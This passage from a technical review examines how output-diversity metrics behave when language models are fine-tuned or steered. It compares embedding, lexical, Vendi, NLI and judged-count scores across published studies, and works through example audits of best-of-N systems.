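On average, the final Think checkpoint kept 38% of the pretrained model's within-prompt embedding distance, the final Instruct checkpoint 34% and the RL-Zero checkpoints 93%. Here are the four scores for the pretrained model and the final Think checkpoint on four of the tasks:

| Task | Words (EAD) | Embedding distance | Vendi | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 6.9 → 2.6 | 1.16 → 1.12 |
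| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 4.6 → 1.6 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 | 5.2 → 1.6 | 1.09 → 0.89 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 1.08 → 0.70 |

Embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks, but the word score rose on 10. The NLI score barely moved on stories or contested questions. The researchers say they can't tell whether the remaining contradictions on contested questions reflect a real range of views or an incoherent model.

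The researchers explain the word score by saying that trained models express the same content in varied language. Repetition within responses may also have contributed. EAD counts the words of all sixteen responses together, so a model that repeats phrases within its responses gets a low score even if its stories differ. Pretrained models often repeat themselves this way at low temperatures. When the researchers sampled the pretrained model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, its word score on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while its embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Less repetition would explain why the word score changed so much more, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

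Karouzos and colleagues also report that output length doesn't explain their results. To check this, they averaged over all 13 models and compared tasks. For example, answers to GSM8K and to a set of factual questions were about equally long, but the factual answers were twice as far apart. This is good evidence that length doesn't determine which tasks have varied answers, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models write stories of different lengths, which is the comparison that matters for word scores.

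Scores designed for one kind of output can also disagree. The researchers measured the diversity of correct programs on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, with two scores, one comparing the programs' structure and the other comparing their embeddings from an encoder built for code. The Instruct checkpoint after preference training had more diverse structures than the pretrained model (0.67 against 0.59) but less diverse embeddings (0.11 against 0.17).

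### Separating lost errors from narrowing among correct answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its outputs become more alike even if it keeps every correct approach. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. For prompts with at least two correct outputs, they computed the mean embedding distance over all 16 outputs and over only the correct ones. When the distance over all outputs drops, the loss of errors can't explain the share of that drop that remains among the correct outputs.

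They report that 83.4% of the drop persisted among correct outputs on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Better accuracy therefore explains little of the narrowing on IFEval and nearly all of it on HumanEval.

The published averages give the same order but higher shares. For the pretrained model and the final Think checkpoint:

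| Task | Distance, all outputs | Distance, correct outputs | Share of the drop that persists | Share reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% | 83.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% | 57–64% (all mathematics) |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% | 38% |

The Instruct checkpoint gives similar figures for IFEval and MBPP (91% and 62%). The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the order of the tasks is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

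One possible cause is that the averages for different models cover different prompts. On HumanEval, the pretrained model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the final Instruct checkpoint solved 98%. The pretrained model's average for correct outputs therefore rests on at most 23 problems. These are probably easy ones, which may have fewer distinct solutions. A repeat of this analysis could avoid the problem by using only the prompts on which both systems have enough correct outputs.

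The Vendi score also rises with the number of texts scored. On GSM8K, the pretrained model had a Vendi score of 1.7 among about 8 correct answers per prompt, and the final Think checkpoint had 1.3 among about 15. The comparison therefore understates the gap in diversity. Scoring the same number of correct answers from each model would remove this bias, and using mean distance would avoid it.

The same split is useful for best-of-N, because a reward model that scores correct answers higher will lower the diversity of all outputs by removing mistakes. If the diversity of correct outputs also falls, selection has narrowed the range of correct answers.

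### Picking a set of scores

For open-ended prompts, mean embedding distance within prompts and a judged count of different answers work well together because they fail in different ways. A word score can also show changes in phrasing, but it can't replace either of them.

Before trusting a score, we can test it on sets whose diversity we know. One set could be sixteen paraphrases of one lighthouse story, and the other sixteen lighthouse stories with different plots, all of similar length. If the second set doesn't score much higher than the first, the score won't detect a steered system that keeps returning the same plot in new words.

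| Score | Set of texts | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams or EAD | Responses to one prompt | Repeated wording | The same idea in new words; changes with length and number of responses |
| Type-token ratio | Pool over many prompts | A large loss of vocabulary overall | Nearly all within-prompt narrowing; changes with the total number of words |
| Mean embedding distance | Responses to one prompt | Responses growing closer in meaning | Loss of rare answers; differences late in long texts |
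| Mean embedding distance | One response to each prompt | Different prompts getting similar responses | Within-prompt narrowing, if the between-prompt component rises |
| Vendi score | Responses to one prompt | Fewer groups of similar responses | Whether small differences matter; rises with the number of responses |
| NLI diversity | Responses to one prompt | Responses that begin to imply one another | Repeated plots with clashing details; counts errors as variety |
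| Judged count of answers | Responses to one prompt | Loss of whole answers or ideas | Changes in how often each remaining answer appears; depends on the judge and the number of responses |
| MAUVE | Two pools over many prompts | A change in the overall mix of outputs | Within-prompt narrowing that leaves the mix unchanged |

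## Judging whether a measured narrowing is a loss

A drop in within-prompt diversity can be good or bad for users. If a system used to give three different dates for one battle and now always gives the right one, its diversity score has dropped, but users are better off. If a story generator used to offer three plots and now offers one, the score may drop by the same amount, but a writer looking for ideas is worse off.

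### Prompts where different answers help

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight categories and define what counts as a meaningful difference in each. They collected five responses to each of 344 prompts from five models, and judge models applied the definitions. The last column shows the average number of different responses from GPT-4o at temperature 1:

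| Kind of prompt | Example | Difference that counts | Different responses out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Another answer (unwanted) | 2.11 |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | 1.50 |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option | 3.14 |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | Another method | 1.27 |
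| Open practical problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | Another solution | 1.30 |
| Information about the world | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective | 1.13 |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Another plot, tone or theme | 1.40 |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Another view | 1.19 |

GPT-4o varied more on questions with one correct answer than on creative writing or advice. If two answers to such a question differ, at least one is wrong, so lowering the 2.11 could help users, while lowering the 1.19 would leave people who want advice with even less choice. An average over all prompts would mix the two effects. (Most of the factual questions came from a deliberately difficult set, so easier ones would probably vary less.)

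More consistent answers are not necessarily better. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o that each question had a single correct answer and asked for five responses in one call. The number of different answers fell to 1.00, but the average quality score for these questions also fell, from 3.74 to 3.48 out of 5. Disagreement between repeated answers can warn a user that the model is unsure, and the user loses that warning when a system always repeats the same wrong answer.

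To validate the definitions, Jain and colleagues asked 11 people whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Judge models that used the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The judges' advantage was greatest on questions with one correct answer, where the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43. On creative writing it was 0.79, within the judges' range of 0.67 to 0.87, though each category had only 15 pairs. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted the responses to differ, so the study doesn't test the researchers' view of where variety is desirable.

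The paper's conclusion about whether more variety lowers quality depended on how the researchers measured both. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, prompts that made GPT-4o's responses more varied also seemed to make them much worse. When they used the task-specific count and a quality checklist written for each prompt, they called the trade-off negligible.

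The detailed results support a weaker claim, that the effect of added variety on quality depends on the kind of prompt. Under the task-specific system prompt, GPT-4o's average quality score across the seven categories where variety is welcome fell from 4.55 to 4.02. The score fell by about one point on both open practical problems and information about the world, but by only a third of a point on creative writing, and it rose slightly on prompts with many correct answers.

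### Who notices which diversity

Verma and colleagues, in their watermarking paper, regard diversity across a dataset as the diversity that users experience. That is true for some users but not for others:

| User | What they receive | Diversity that affects them |
|---|---|---|
| One person asking once | One response | Neither |
| One person asking for alternatives | Several responses to one prompt | Within-prompt |
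| Many people asking the same question | One response each to the same prompt | Within-prompt |
| One person asking many different things | One response to each prompt | Across-prompt |
| Someone building a dataset | One or more responses to each of many prompts | Across-prompt, and within-prompt if they draw several per prompt |

For a person who asks only once, narrowing can even be an advantage. Suppose 60% of users want a mystery and 40% want a romance. The base model writes the two in those proportions, whatever the user wants, and the steered system always writes a mystery. The share of users who get what they want within a given number of tries is:

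| Tries | Base model | Steered system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% |

A test that shows each user one story would favour the steered system, but it would not reveal that 40% of users can never get the story they want, however often they try.

When many people ask the same question and get the same answer, none of them can see the repetition, but it may still matter to the group. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without help from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The essays written with help were more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how shared assistance could make each author easier to read while making a population's writing more uniform. For factual questions, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) raises the concern that a narrow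 range of AI answers could narrow what people collectively know. Only the essay experiment measured an effect on people's writing, and it tested help from a model, not a steering method.

The claim by Verma and colleagues fits well when a dataset builder draws one response per prompt, because the dataset's diversity then depends on across-prompt diversity. It becomes misleading when the builder draws many responses per prompt. Suppose the builder generates 100 stories from each of 100 prompts, and the system uses a single plot for each prompt, different from the plots for the others. About 99% of all pairs of stories have different plots, but the 10,000 stories contain only 100 plots.

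### Counting only the responses worth having

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value if the responses are unusable. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, accounts for both the quality of the responses and how much they differ.

They tested it first on programs, because a computer can check both conditions. Each of 108 prompts described some input, such as lists of four numbers, and let the model decide what to do with it. They sampled 32 programs per prompt and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. They treated two valid programs as the same if all their outputs matched.

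They also used 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1-mini rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pair received this score:

```
quality of story 1  ×  quality of story 2  ×  (1 − similarity)
```

For versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average scores with a plain prompt were, in percent:

| Version | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Quality-weighted diversity |
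|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

The pretrained model ranks first on diversity alone but last when quality is included. Its stories are 2.8 times as diverse as those of the reinforcement learning version, but their quality is 2.8 times lower. The formula multiplies by quality twice, so the lower quality cuts the pretrained model's score almost eightfold, which outweighs its greater diversity.

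The evidence for a ranking among the other three versions is weaker. The paper reports a large advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning on stories, but its table shows the supervised version slightly ahead. The difference was not statistically significant in a repeat with other creative writing prompts. The paper also reports a similar reversal for programs, but its raw scores for wording and embeddings point in the opposite direction from its statistical tests. The comparison of pretrained and further-trained models on stories is therefore the safest evidence of a reversal.

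A quality-weighted diversity score can rise without the good responses becoming more varied. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, models with preference training generally repeated themselves more than supervised models. The preference-trained models still scored higher overall because they wrote many more valid programs.

The number of responses someone draws can determine which system is more useful. Suppose one in four of the base model's stories is good, and the good ones all have different plots. A steered system writes only good stories but uses just six plots. In 16 draws, the base model provides about four good plots and the steered system up to six. In 64 draws, the base model provides about 16 and the steered system still no more than six. A dataset builder who can discard three-quarters of the stories would do better with the base model. The paper's comparisons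 used 32 draws, and the researchers ask whether some models would run out of new programs sooner than others with more draws.

Anyone reusing the measure should also check how it scores a pair with one valid and one invalid response. The paper's main formula for programs counts such a pair as completely different. A set of sixteen copies of one working program and sixteen broken programs would then score 0.52, although it contains only one distinct working program. An appendix gives a safer version, in which a pair scores zero unless both programs are valid.

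### When the quality bar encodes one taste

A quality bar can exclude responses because they are unusual. When Shypula and colleagues repeated their evaluation with creative writing, they told the judge model to consider a story's hook, conflict, rising and falling action, and resolution. Kafka's own ending to the policeman story might lose marks for resolving nothing. If a steering method eliminated such endings, a quality-weighted score would hardly reflect the loss. The researchers also warn that a judge model's scores for text are harder to interpret than a program's test results, and may be open to gaming.

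Jain and colleagues provide examples of how a reward model can separate equally good answers. A judge with a checklist had rated all of these responses "very good", but the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored them differently:

| Request | Higher-scoring response | Lower-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number from 1 to 100 | 42 (0.35) | 6 (−0.25) |
| Tell a riddle | One about a map (0.92) | One about footsteps (0.07) |
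| Suggest a gift for a 25th birthday | A star map (0.53) | A cooking class (0.13) |

Best-of-N with this reward model would never return that 6 if that 42 was among the candidates, even though 42 is no better an answer. If an auditor used the same reward model with a pass mark of 0.3, every response in the last column would fail, and their disappearance would look like an improvement in quality. The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

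Using the same reward model to select and judge responses also guarantees a good score. Suppose the pass mark is the base model's median reward, so that half of its responses pass. A best-of-16 response fails only if all 16 candidates fall below the median, which happens once in 65,536 runs. The pass rate would rise from 50% to almost 100% even if the rewards were random numbers.

In a better audit, people or a judge unrelated to the reward model decide only whether each response does what the prompt asked. The auditor should also sort the failed responses by plot or viewpoint and read some of them. If one viewpoint accounts for most of the failures, the bar may be measuring taste rather than whether responses follow the prompt.

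### One audit and three verdicts

Suppose an operator compares best-of-16 with its base model at the same temperature. People who don't know which system wrote a response mark it as acceptable or not. The results are:

| Measure | Base model | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt distance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Across-prompt distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of acceptable responses | 70% | 85% |

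The across-prompt distance stayed the same because the between-prompt component rose from 0.45 to 0.55. That rise doesn't help people who repeat a prompt. To find out whether they have lost anything useful, the operator has to measure distance only between acceptable responses, much as Karouzos and colleagues did with correct answers.

Assume for simplicity that the share of acceptable responses is the same for every prompt. Both responses are then acceptable in 49% of the base model's same-prompt pairs and 72% of the steered system's. The results above could come from either of these systems:

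| Average distance | Factual assistant, base | Factual assistant, best-of-16 | Story generator, base | Story generator, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses acceptable | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| All other pairs | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For the factual assistant, the whole drop comes from fewer unacceptable answers. The operator can claim that answers to repeated questions are more consistent and more often acceptable. Before calling the assistant more reliable, the operator should also count the questions that get the same wrong answer in every run, because that number can rise even while the average share of acceptable answers improves.

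The distance between the story generator's acceptable stories has fallen by about a third. The operator may claim that more of the stories are acceptable, but not that the system preserves the base model's diversity. A score that gives zero to any pair with an unacceptable story would barely change, from 0.127 to 0.123. Someone who asks for two stories and uses whatever arrives therefore gets about as much usable variety as before, but a writer who discards the bad stories and keeps asking for more will find the good ones noticeably more alike.

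A survey simulator needs a different test because it should give each answer as often as real people would. A minority opinion is therefore not a bad response, and a higher share of acceptable answers could even mean that the judges marked down unpopular views. The base model is not a reliable standard either, since Shypula and colleagues note that earlier studies found models may not reflect the diversity of whole human populations.

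For a yes-or-no question, distance can be defined as the share of pairs that disagree. If most answers are yes, a distance of 0.30 in the base model means that 82% say yes and 18% say no, and a distance of 0.20 after steering means 89% and 11%. If 18% of real respondents say no, steering has removed more than a third of the minority, but if 11% do, it has corrected the base model. If 82% of real respondents say no, the base model has the right distance but the wrong majority. From the audit, the operator can therefore claim only that simulated respondents disagree less often than before. To claim that they represent the public, the operator would have to compare the share of each answer with real survey results, question by question.
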